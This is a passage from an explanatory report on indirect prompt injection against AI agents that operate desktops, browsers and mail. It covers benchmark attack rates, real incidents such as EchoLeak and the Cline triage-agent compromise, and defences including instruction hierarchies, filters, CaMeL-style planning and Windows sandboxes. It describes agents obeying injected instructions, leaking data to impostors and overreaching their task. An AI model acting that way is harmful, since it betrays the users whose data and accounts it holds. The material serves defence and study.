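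WASP's attacks were also fairly easy to resist. One of its user tasks was to post a fixed comment on a software bug report, and *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent could do this without reading the description that contained the attack. That paper's stronger version makes the comment depend on the description. According to *ceLLMate* (2025), by December 2025 WASP's fixed attacks had so little effect on newer models that they were no longer a meaningful test of defences.

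OS-Harm, by Kuntz and colleagues (2025), covers more kinds of danger, with 150 tasks in desktop programs such as a mail client and a code editor. *OSGuard* (2026) describes OS-Harm's three parts as deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection, and bad behaviour by the model itself. The agents Kuntz and colleagues tested, which ran on models including o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were fairly vulnerable even to simple, fixed injections. A language model judged whether each run had been safe. Liao and colleagues object that an injection can mislead the judge as well as the agent, and instead used scripts that check the computer's state.

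*VPI-Bench* (2025) tested hostile instructions displayed on web pages, using 306 cases across five platforms. Attacks succeeded up to 51% of the time against agents that operate a computer and up to 100% against agents that work only in a browser. These are the worst results, not averages, and they show that some agents had practically no resistance on some websites.

### Current models

The figures for 2026 are much lower, though they come mostly from the companies that make the models. VentureBeat describes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In a coding environment, one attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the agent worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. Liao and colleagues tricked the same model half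 the time. The success rate depends on the attack and the environment, so no single number describes how safe the model is. A cross-application agent that works from the screen is much closer to the graphical test than to the coding one.

Anthropic's models improved quickly after that. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports that the model's largest safety gains as an agent were in resisting injection, including during computer use. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That is an excellent result, but the true rate could still be above zero. A model with a true rate of 2.3% would get through 129 independent tests without a successful attack about one time in twenty. In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, where attackers get 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

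In September, Anthropic described Fable 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the outside test. However, when one of Anthropic's filters blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead, and the test results include those cases. The developer paddo (2026) writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the older model, which would make the safeguards' fallback the weak point. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews its system card, which again covers prompt injection. The results of Fable 5.2's predecessors suggest that at most a low single-digit percentage of attacks would succeed against it in tests of this kind.

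OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find successful attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the results from August. Direct attacks, in which the attacker types the prompt, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time, while indirect attacks, in which the instructions are in emails, web pages, files or other content, succeeded 3.77% of the time. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) covers OpenAI's October results, in which GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, so about 2.9% succeeded, compared with 0.01% of direct attacks. The higher indirect rate is bad news for cross-application agents because nearly all the hostile text they meet is indirect.

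OpenAI also says that its flagship GPT-6 Astra, which GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in November, acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when someone asks an agent for something harmful, such as help with fraud. This is weak evidence about injection, because resisting a stranger's hidden instructions is a different ability. Cheaper models matter too, since a dictation or writing tool may well use one for speed. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports progress against injection with Claude Haiku 5.5.

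The most telling evidence on Google's Gemini 4 comes from *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark that tests models on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its maker, PromptArmor, says it is the only known benchmark in which any attack has worked against Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so the claim promotes its business, but it also concedes that the attacks in other benchmarks fail. Gemini's resistance to attack has improved since earlier versions. SecurityWeek, reporting on the paper *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, says that in Google's own email test, an attack that keeps revising its wording succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5.

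So the attack success rates from 2025 are out of date. An agent with a current model should resist most of the fixed attacks in WASP or OS-Harm. Hostile instructions in captured content still succeed more often than direct attacks, and agents that use a graphical interface have still been easier to mislead than those in a narrow coding environment. However, incompetence no longer protects agents. They can now finish long tasks, so an attack that diverts one is much more likely to succeed completely than it was in early 2025.

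It is also unclear how much of the improvement would remain under better attacks. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that weak attacks reveal little about a system's susceptibility, so the company uses attacks that adjust to the model. A low rate is good evidence only if the testers tried hard. Reco, another security vendor, put a false internal note into a customer record that an agent running on Claude Fable 5 was reading. The agent had been instructed never to obey text in such records, but it followed the note and looked up an unrelated company's sales data. One demonstration can't establish a rate, but it shows that a model with a 2.8% rate in Gray Swan's test could still fail at a fairly ordinary office task.

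### What a rate means in use

An agent may meet hostile text many times, so even a low success rate per exposure can add up to a high overall risk. If each exposure succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n exposures succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1% per exposure and 100 exposures, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Success rate per exposure | 10 exposures | 100 exposures | 1,000 exposures |
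|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

An exposure here means one hostile instruction that reaches the model, not one email or screenshot. Most people's mail contains few such instructions, if any. TechRepublic similarly notes that OpenAI's percentages measure how often attacks succeed in OpenAI's tests, not how likely a customer is to suffer a breach. To estimate the chance of a breach, one would also need to know how often customers face attacks of that quality and whether the other conditions for harm hold.

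Real exposures aren't independent either. Suppose there are 100 known attacks, and one always works on a model while the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%. A user who meets the same randomly chosen attack 100 times has a 1% chance of harm, because an attack that fails once will keep failing. A user who meets each of the 100 attacks once is certain to be harmed. A calculation that assumes independence gives 63% for both users.

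The results for Opus 4.6 show this effect. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and within 200 attempts the attacker succeeded in about four-fifths of cases. If the attempts had been independent, at least one would have succeeded practically every time. The rate was lower presumably because some scenarios are much harder for the attacker than others.

Attackers can also refine their instructions between attempts by keeping the wordings that almost work. The success rate then rises with each attempt, so the rate for a single attempt can greatly understate the risk. A successful attack can also have lasting effects, for instance if the agent saves the hostile instruction in its memory or in the summary of a recorded day and reads it again later.

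Different users' agents often run the same model, so they may nearly all react alike to a hostile email. If an attacker sends one email to 10,000 people whose agents each have a 1% chance of obeying it, an average of 100 agents will obey, whether or not the chances are independent. But if the agents react alike, most such emails will harm nobody and an occasional one will harm thousands. A company that has seen no successful attack for a year could still be vulnerable to such an attack.

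### Attacks outside the laboratory

Demonstrations of flaws in products people use fall between laboratory tests and real attacks. Examples include the Gemini demonstrations by Nassi and colleagues and by Tenable, and EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025. Cross describes how hostile instructions in an email could have made Copilot send a company's data to an outsider without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it hadn't affected any customers. Unlike tests on a copied website, such cases prove that an attack was possible in a real product, but they don't show that anyone came to harm.

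People have also hidden instructions in real documents. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers, by authors from 14 institutions, with concealed text that told AI systems to review them favourably. The authors hoped that a reviewer would give the paper to a chatbot. It isn't known whether any of the papers got a better review as a result.

An attack in February 2026 did more damage. Cline, a coding tool, used an AI agent to sort bug reports. A security researcher showed that text in a report's title could take control of the agent. An attacker apparently used that weakness to steal the credentials with which Cline publishes its software, then released an altered version that installed the agent OpenClaw on users' computers. People downloaded it about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it. OpenClaw isn't malware, but the attacker could have delivered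 malware the same way.

Neither of these attacks went through an agent operating someone's desktop. The Cline case is still close to the invitation example, since a stranger wrote a line of text and an agent with access the stranger lacked read it during routine work. The widely reported trouble with Meta's Muse is different, because nobody has shown that an outsider's instructions caused it.

The cost of real attacks is hard to establish. Cross quotes an IBM figure of $5.89 million for the average breach caused by prompt injection. That average doesn't show how many breaches there were, and the losses of large companies are a poor guide to what an individual might lose. Many successful attacks are probably never recognized as prompt injection. If the agent sent the login code to whoever wrote the invitation, the evidence would be one sentence in a reply that the user never reread. The user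 would later find a strange login to the account and might assume that someone had guessed the password.

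## Keeping captured content from steering the agent

An agent that reads the invitation also reads the hostile instruction in it. Developers can make the model less likely to obey that instruction by training the model or filtering its input. They can also assume the model will sometimes obey, and design the surrounding software so that obeying does no harm. A good design can rule out some attacks altogether, but it also prevents the agent from doing some of the things people want from it.

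### Ranking the sources of instructions

AI companies train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources that text can come from. OpenAI puts its own rules first, then the app developer's instructions, then the user's, and last whatever the model's tools return, including emails and web pages. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking with sets. Let B₀ be every response the model could give, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of source i, counting from the top. Then:

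Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, unless that leaves no responses, in which case Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

So the model ignores a lower-ranked instruction only if it conflicts with a higher one. The hostile line doesn't conflict with the user's request, because the agent can accept the invitation and also send the login code. Taken literally, the ranking protects the code only if a higher-ranked instruction forbids sending it, such as a developer's rule against acting on requests found in emails.

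Guo and colleagues use simple exercises to train a model to follow the ranking. Each exercise has a high-ranked rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a short program that checks whether a response followed it. An attacking model writes a lower-ranked message meant to make the model in training break the rule, tests it on that model, and revises it. The model in training receives a reward for following the rule. Some exercises contain harmless requests that only look forbidden, because a model could otherwise learn to refuse everything.

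This training cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5 Mini from 36.2% of tasks to 11.7%, in tests by 127 paid workers who revised their attempts as they went. However, the workers attacked the model in short text exercises, not as an agent with access to a mailbox. The trained model was also slightly less pleasant to use, winning 66% of chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 71%.

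A ranking works only if text is labeled with its true source. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that text in a privileged slot gains influence because the model was trained to trust that slot. A writing tool that copies a selected email into the user's message therefore gives the sender's words the same rank as the user's.

OpenAI has since trained models against a much stronger attacker, GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how the attacker learned by playing against a group of models that were rewarded for resisting it and finishing their tasks. In scenarios new to GPT-Red, its attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One type of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but under 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer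 model failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears because the model had trained against the same attacker.

### Filters

A filter is a separate program, usually a small AI model, that inspects captured content before the main model receives it or checks the main model's output before the agent acts on it. Developers can add a filter without retraining the main model.

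Filters help somewhat. When Guo and colleagues added a monitor that checked each response of the trained GPT-5 Mini, the human attackers' success rate fell from 11.7% to 7.1%. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6 also helped, but attackers with 200 attempts still broke more than half of the graphical-interface scenarios.

A hostile instruction can read like an office policy or a routine step in the user's task, so a filter strict enough to block it would also block many legitimate emails.

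### Attackers who adapt

Developers have often tested defences on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt. Some were meant to stop instructions injected by strangers, others to stop users from getting harmful answers. For most of them, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero. The researchers' software proposed an attack, scored the result, and used the score to improve the next attack. They also ran a competition with over 500 human participants.

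| Defence against injection | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter the text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
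| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On fixed attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1%, and Meta SecAlign 2%.

The attackers could try many times, and some received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. The invitation's sender lacks these advantages on the user's computer, but he can install the same agent on his own machine and practise there first. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. They note that in image recognition, training gave real protection only when it included generating new attacks against the model as the model learned. OpenAI's recent training does this, so the 2025 results don't show that it will fail in the same way.

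In October 2026, Seip, Markovinović and Hein ran ten difficult injection tasks through Anthropic's computer-use service with its standard safeguards on (*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, 2026). Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and finished the user's task each time. Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice, both times because of an email from an address resembling a colleague's, and sent a sales report to the impostor. Ten tasks are too few to establish a failure rate for either model.

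### The Rule of Two

The remaining defences assume that an injection will sometimes work. The simplest is Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which says that within one session an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- A: it processes content from untrusted sources.
- B: it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

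If an agent needs all three, a person has to approve its actions, or another reliable check has to replace that approval.

In Meta's example, a spam message contains instructions for an email assistant to forward the user's inbox. Removing any one property stops the theft. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without private data, or send mail only when the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change which two properties it has partway through a session. For instance, it could search the web, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens private files.

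The first option is impossible for an invitation from a stranger. The second is possible if the agent gets only that email and permission to add calendar entries, so that it has almost nothing to leak. Under the third, the user reads the reply before the agent sends it.

The rule is easy to apply, but it's coarse. An agent that can see the whole screen and type has all three properties as soon as it starts, so strictly speaking it always needs supervision. Meta also says the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, such as Muse giving a buyer its user's home address.

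### Separating planning from reading

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting the agent into two models. A planner decides what to do but never receives untrusted content, and a reader processes that content but can't act. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, develops the idea:

1. The planner gets the user's request and a list of available actions, and writes the whole plan as a short program.
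2. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, carries out the plan.
3. When the plan needs a fact from an email, the interpreter passes the email to the reader, which has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the reader's answer under a name, such as "date", and the planner never sees the answer.
5. Before each action, the interpreter checks a policy that allows or refuses it.

If the reader obeys a hostile instruction, the most it can do is return a false answer, because nothing it writes can add a step to the plan. That answer can still do damage, for example by giving the wrong address for a reply. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the design, explains that CaMeL deals with this by tagging each value with its source and who may read it. The policy in step 5 uses these tags.

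Such tags are information-flow labels, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes two kinds. A confidentiality label records who may see the data, and an integrity label records which sources influenced it. When software combines two pieces of data, the result carries the restrictions of both, so only people allowed to read both pieces may read the result.

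CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. In this benchmark, agents use structured interfaces for mail, calendars and similar services. That is a small loss for a guarantee that injected text can't add actions to the plan. The guarantee doesn't cover requests such as "do what this email asks", because the planner can't write that plan without reading the email.

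### The invitation under a fixed plan

Suppose the user's mail and calendar programs offer structured interfaces, and the user asks the agent to accept the invitation if the evening is free. The planner writes all the steps below before any software opens the email.

| Planned step | What the sender can still change |
|---|---|
| Get the selected email | Its wording |
| Have the reader extract the event's name, date and time | All three values |
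| Check whether the user is free then, and stop if not | Whether the plan continues, through the date he gives |
| Add the event to the calendar | The name, date and time of the entry |
| Send an acceptance with the event's name and date to the address the email came from | The name and date in the reply |

The hostile line can't make the agent open the chat, because no step opens it. The sender can still give a false date, just as he could give one to a human assistant.

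If the agent's software gives the reader a screenshot of the whole screen instead of the email's text, the screenshot also includes the chat. A reader that follows instructions in the content it is given could then return the six digits as the event's "name", and the last step would send them to the attacker even though the plan hasn't changed.

The labels prevent this. The user and the sender may both read the email, but the sender may not read the chat. Anything the reader extracts from a picture of both windows may go only to people allowed to read both. Only the user qualifies, so the interpreter blocks the reply. A rule that merely permitted outgoing mail wouldn't stop the reply because, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, an injected instruction can put private data in a plausible email.

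The interpreter would also refuse an honest reply containing the correct date, because the date came from the same screenshot and has the same label. The user would then have to approve the reply or send it by hand. Capturing only the email's text is safer and also lets the agent send the reply, since the email's sender is allowed to read everything extracted from that text.

### Choosing a click without seeing the screen

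This approach works well with structured interfaces, but an agent that operates windows has to look at the screen before it can choose its next click, and the screen contains text from strangers. Showing the screen to the planner ends the planner's separation from untrusted content. Otherwise, another component has to locate the "Accept" button, and captured content can influence the location it reports.

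Policies are also harder to write for clicks than for a command like "send email", which always means the same thing. A click at a given point might open a menu or delete an account, depending on what is on the screen there.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the planner prepare for many possible screens without seeing any of them. The plan includes questions for the reader, such as whether a login page is showing, and a branch for each answer. The reader also supplies the positions of buttons. These plans are much longer than the average AgentDojo plan, with 213 lines of code compared with about 52, and 41 tool calls compared with 5. They also had 40 branches, and roughly half of each plan never ran.

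The headline result is that the agent keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. Of 109 desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, the protected version completed 62 (57%) within five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first. Allowing five attempts is impractical for a task such as answering an invitation, because each attempt might send a reply. The design also used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for) as the unprotected agent.

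The attacker can still influence which branch the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, an advertisement can pose as a cookie notice so that a planned click on the notice opens the attacker's website. They tried two defenses, comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to check the reader's answer, but their attacks got past both. They also left out CaMeL's data policies, because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to assess. Their design therefore prevents the attacker from adding steps but gives much weaker protection to the data those steps use.

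Other designs give the planner a little more information. *Kaer* (2026) lets the planner revise the plan when a step fails, but reports the failure only through a fixed message, which may not contain enough information to fix the problem. With one of the three models tested, *Kaer* completed fewer tasks than any of the four systems it was compared with. In *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), the planner judges one element of a web page at a time, so it can't compare the prices of two products.

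### Hiding what strangers wrote

The planner could also see the screen with the untrusted parts covered. In the mail program, it would see the toolbar and the "Accept" button, with a blank area where the email is. The software would need to know which parts to cover.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* relies on website owners to label untrusted content, because they know which parts of their pages show reviews or comments. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also relies on owners, but adds labels for private data. Its software hides untrusted or private text behind placeholders. The planner can request a hidden value, but once it has received untrusted text, the user must approve any action that could use their account.

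Zverev and colleagues tested this on 28 imitation websites, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed that an attacker could choose a model's response whenever the model received the attacker's text. No attack succeeded with any of the five models, and the agents completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the tasks. This is stronger evidence than a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks, because the result doesn't depend on how well a model resists malicious instructions.

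It depends on correct labels and on the user's decisions. The agents asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. The test assumed a user who always decided correctly, but real users approve nearly everything. The labels identify readers by website, so on a webmail site they can't distinguish the invitation's sender from the user's sister.

Few desktop programs are likely to label their content for agents. SA-CUA, the design by Seip and colleagues, infers the labels from the accessibility tree. A model receives a window's structure without its text and proposes rules for which parts only the program or website itself can write. Everything else stays covered, including anything missing from the tree, so a gap in the tree makes the agent less capable but not less safe. On 160 screens that the researchers labelled by hand, no free text from strangers got through. The rules also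 covered 56% to 77% of the trusted elements, depending on the model and the type of screen.

The agent still needs some of the hidden information. SA-CUA lets a value through only if it matches something the software already has from a trusted source, such as the user's request or contact book. To check a colleague's address, for example, the software looks up the colleague in the contact book and requires the two addresses to match exactly. No model judges whether the address seems right, so the email's wording can't influence the check. This would have stopped the impostor who got the sales report from Claude Sonnet 5.

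### What the protection costs

Seip and colleagues compared an unprotected agent, their own version of the CaMeL design for computer use, and SA-CUA. These are their results with Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, as the planner.

| Tasks completed | No protection | CaMeL for computer use | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 tasks with hostile instructions mixed into useful ones | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
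| 78 tasks in which the attacker swaps a value, such as an address | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| 36 ordinary desktop tasks | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| 99 ordinary website tasks | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

When the agent had no protection, attacks succeeded in 46.2% of the first group and 43.6% of the second. None succeeded with either design, but the tests used a fixed set of attacks, so the lack of successes is weak evidence on its own. A better reason for confidence is that the planner never receives the hostile text, provided the rules for covering it are right.

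SA-CUA does well on the first two groups partly because its designers built its checks with such tasks in mind. The ordinary tasks better reflect daily use, and it completes only slightly more than half as many of them as the unprotected agent. It also uses 7.5 times as many tokens, or 4.2 times if the provider stores the repeated parts of the input. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that tracking labels can make agents too slow for uses where delay matters, which would include dictation.

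Many of the failures come from facts that the software can't check anywhere else, such as the date of the invitation, which only the sender knows. If the user says "accept the dinner next Thursday", SA-CUA can compare the email with the request. If the user says only "add the date to my calendar", it probably has nothing to compare the email with and has to ask. A vague request saves the user effort by letting the email supply the details, but an attacker can tamper with those details.

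SA-CUA protects the agent's decisions from outsiders, but it doesn't keep the user's data confidential. Seip and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could still reveal private information by mistake, for example in a public post. To keep the login code safe from the agent's errors, the user needs a limit on what the agent can access.

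## Sandboxes around the agent

A sandbox limits what the agent can do, whereas training, filters and fixed plans try to control what it decides to do. If the hostile line in the invitation were an instruction to delete the user's photos, the model might follow it, but the attempt would fail if the sandbox blocked access to the photos.

Isolation needs to protect the device from the agent, which may make mistakes or follow a stranger's instructions. It also needs to protect the agent from other software, because a program that can change the agent's settings or feed it input can use whatever access the user has given the agent. Companies mostly advertise how well they contain the agent and say less about how they protect it.

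### What counts as a sandbox

A permission covers one resource, such as the microphone or the mail folder. An ordinary desktop program can also access everything the operating system doesn't guard, which on Windows includes nearly all of the user's files. A sandboxed program can reach only what somebody has listed, and the same limit applies to any program it starts. Each permission adds to what the program can reach, so a sandbox with enough permissions protects very little.

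The boundary also has to hold whatever the model does. Microsoft wrote in *Microsoft Execution Containers* in October 2026 that "an agent cannot be its own security authority". A line in the prompt telling the agent to stay out of the chat is not a sandbox, because the model may ignore it. A list of allowed apps that the agent maker's software checks is better because it doesn't depend on the model, but it fails if that software has a flaw.

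Running an agent in a background window does not sandbox it. Gemini's background window on the Mac keeps the agent from interrupting the user's typing, but the mail program in that window is the user's own, signed in to the same account and able to open the same files.

### Agent workspace on Windows

Microsoft announced a sandbox for cross-application agents, called agent workspace, on 16 October 2025. The first agent to use it was Copilot Actions, which clicks, types and scrolls in Windows programs. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) explains the design. Each agent gets its own Windows account and works in a separate session, like the one Windows creates when a second person signs in to a shared computer. The agent has its own desktop and sees little of what happens on the user's.

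Windows treats the agent as another user. If early testers tried to shut down their computers while Copilot Actions had a conversation open, they could get a warning that someone else was still using the PC and might lose unsaved work.

The agent has a standard account without administrator rights. It can use any program installed for all users and any folder that all users share. It can't open most of the user's personal folder, but it can request access to six subfolders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Downloads alone may contain bank statements, contracts and scanned passports.

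The workspace is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and this enables it for everyone who uses the computer. On a family PC, the parent who reads the warning in the settings may not be the person who later gives an agent a task.

That warning concerns cross-prompt injection, Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection. Microsoft writes that malicious content in a document or in part of a program's window can override the agent's instructions, and that the agent may then send out data or install malware. It recommends that people read about these risks before they turn the feature on. Microsoft assumes that the agent will sometimes follow malicious instructions, and uses the sandbox to try to limit the harm.

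Microsoft also wrote in its October announcement that the workspace rests on recognised security boundaries, which it will defend under its usual rules for fixing flaws. Recall's display program has no such status, which is why Microsoft could close Alexander Hagenah's report in 2026 without a fix. If a researcher finds a way for an agent to get from its session into the user's, Microsoft should have to treat that as a vulnerability.

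The documents are vaguer about activity records. Microsoft aims to let people observe everything an agent does and distinguish it from what the user does. It also states that agents must be able to produce logs and that Windows "should be able to verify" them with a tamper-evident audit log, in which later changes are detectable. At its Ignite conference in November 2025, Microsoft described the workspace as auditable. The agent's separate account already helps, because Windows can record a changed file under the agent's name. The documents present the tamper-evident log as a principle but don't describe where a user would find it.

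### From October 2025 to late 2026

In October, Microsoft promised that an agent would get access only to resources the user had explicitly allowed. But in the version testers received in November, turning on the workspace gave any agent that needed files read and write access to the six folders. Users could withhold the folders only by turning the whole feature off.

Windows Latest objected to giving agents access to some of the most personal places on a PC when Microsoft itself had called the agents unpredictable. It asked why Windows users should test something that needed separate accounts and tamper-evident logs, and cited Recall as a reason for distrust. Tom's Hardware wrote that it remained to be seen whether Microsoft's claims about isolation would hold. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature* pointed out that the administrator's switch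 applies to every account on the machine.

Some of this criticism is unfair, because a company that builds a container for risky software has to explain the risk. Windows Latest itself thought the design looked smart in theory. But the complaint about the folders was justified, and Microsoft changed that part within weeks. Starting with a test version that Microsoft documented on 5 December 2025, agents need the user's permission to open files in the six folders. On a settings page for each agent, the user can choose to always allow access, be asked every time, or never allow it.

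These choices apply to an agent and cover all six folders together. A user who wants the agent to save one PDF in Documents has to let it into Pictures as well, and can't allow reading while forbidding changes. macOS 27.3 offers a finer choice of folders, but it can't separate reading from changes either. The December version also moved agent connectors, which offer structured interfaces to apps and Windows tools, into the workspace by default. Windows now asks the user before an agent may run them.

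Microsoft previewed a broader toolkit, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), in June 2026 and released it on 7 October. Developers list the files and network destinations that a program may use, and MXC picks a suitable container and enforces the list. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes containers ranging from a restricted process to a separate session to a computer in the cloud. Coding agents have benefited most so far. Microsoft planned to support only non-interactive sessions at first, which are of little use to an agent that works by clicking on windows.

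### Restricted processes

The lightest container restricts a single process. It runs on the user's own desktop, but Windows blocks it from files and network addresses that aren't on its allowed list. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, uses this kind of container to run the code it writes. According to CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026), MXC offers such containers on Windows 11, macOS and Linux.

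Microsoft gives the example of an agent that updates a website. The agent may change the site's files and read the live server's configuration, but not alter that configuration. It might decide that altering the configuration is the quickest way to finish the job, which would be technically reasonable but could take the website down. The container blocks the change whether or not it is a good idea.

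This works much less well for an agent that clicks in other programs. The agent's software can run in a tight container, but if it is allowed to send clicks to the mail program, that program carries them out with its own access, outside the container. Claude's Cowork mode on the desktop, for example, runs the code that Claude writes in a virtual machine, but when Claude operates other apps through the screen, it does so on the user's real desktop.

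### Virtual machines and rented computers

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own copy of the operating system, including the kernel, which is the system's core. A small separate program, the hypervisor, keeps the virtual machine apart from the rest of the computer. Two sessions on one PC share a kernel, so a flaw in it could let a program cross from the agent's session to the user's. To get out of a virtual machine, an attacker would also have to find a flaw in the hypervisor.

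Windows Sandbox is a virtual machine that comes with some editions of Windows. It starts as a fresh copy of Windows each time and deletes everything when the user closes it. This works well for opening a suspicious file, but it is awkward for an assistant because the user's programs and accounts aren't there. Microsoft says that agent workspace is more efficient for common tasks. It is also developing micro-VMs, which keep a virtual machine's separate kernel but use fewer resources, partly because it says language models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes. Micro-VMs were still experimental in October 2026.

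The virtual machine can also run in a data centre. Windows 365 for Agents, which became generally available in June 2026, rents companies cloud PCs for agents to work on. Licensing School's *GA of Windows 365 for Agents* gives the price as $0.40 per hour of use, plus another $5 a month if the PC must always be available. An agent that worked for an hour every day would cost about $12 a month on demand, and one that ran continuously would cost nearly $290. Customers also need licences for two Microsoft management products and an Azure subscription, according to schneider.im's *Microsoft Windows 365 for Agents*, which makes the product unsuitable for households.

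Microsoft argues that an attacker who takes over a cloud PC gets only a disposable machine, separate from the user's own. Two additions from November 2026 weaken that argument a little. Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) announces a preview in which agents on cloud PCs can use applications on a company's own premises, and a private preview of cloud PCs that persist from one task to the next. Companies want both because much of their work happens in old programs that offer agents no structured interface. But an attacker on a cloud PC connected to on-premises applications may be able to reach the company's internal systems, and anything harmful that the agent saves on a persistent PC will remain there during later tasks.

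### A second display on a phone

Android can run an app on a virtual display, a screen that exists only in the phone's memory. Google's Android agent works in this kind of virtual window while the user does something else. The agent gets screenshots of that window, so they don't include a chat open on the real screen. The agent's taps also can't land in whatever app the user has just opened.

The app on the second display is still the same app, signed in to the same account, with the same saved cards and addresses. A virtual display by itself is therefore more like a background window than a separate Windows session. Google's limit on which apps the agent may use gives more protection, since it would keep the agent out of the chat even if the agent tried to open it.

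The table compares these arrangements when their makers' software works as intended.

| Arrangement and example | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Background window (Gemini on the Mac) | Collisions between the user's typing and the agent's | Everything the agent's permissions cover |
| Virtual display (Google's agent on Android) | Pictures of the user's own screen, and taps in the wrong app | The accounts and data in every app the agent may use |
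| Restricted process (GitHub Copilot CLI with MXC) | Unlisted files and network addresses, for code in the container | Anything the agent does outside the container, including clicks in other programs |
| Separate session (Windows agent workspace) | The user's desktop and clipboard, most personal data, and changes that need an administrator | The six folders if the user allows them, shared folders, signed-in accounts, and kernel flaws |
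| Virtual machine on the device (Windows Sandbox) | The user's files and programs, unless the user shares them, and most attacks through the kernel | Signed-in accounts, and whatever the user copies in |
| Rented computer (Windows 365 for Agents) | The user's whole device | Signed-in accounts, any company systems connected to it, and the provider's own access |

Nearly every row includes signed-in accounts in some form. A stronger sandbox protects the device better but does not protect signed-in accounts such as email.

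### The invitation inside a sandbox

If the user gives the invitation task to an agent in a Windows agent workspace, the chat window with the login code stays on the user's desktop and doesn't appear in the agent's screenshots. If the agent starts the chat program on its own desktop, the program should open without the user's conversations, because programs normally keep their data and saved sign-ins in parts of the user's folder that the agent's account can't read. This keeps the code safe without the user having to remember to exclude the chat app.

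The mail program opens empty for the same reason, so the agent can't read the invitation. To make the agent useful, the user has to sign it in to the mail account or connect it some other way. The mail service then treats the agent's requests as the user's. The next table shows what hostile lines could achieve at that point if the model obeyed them.

| What the hostile line asks for | What happens |
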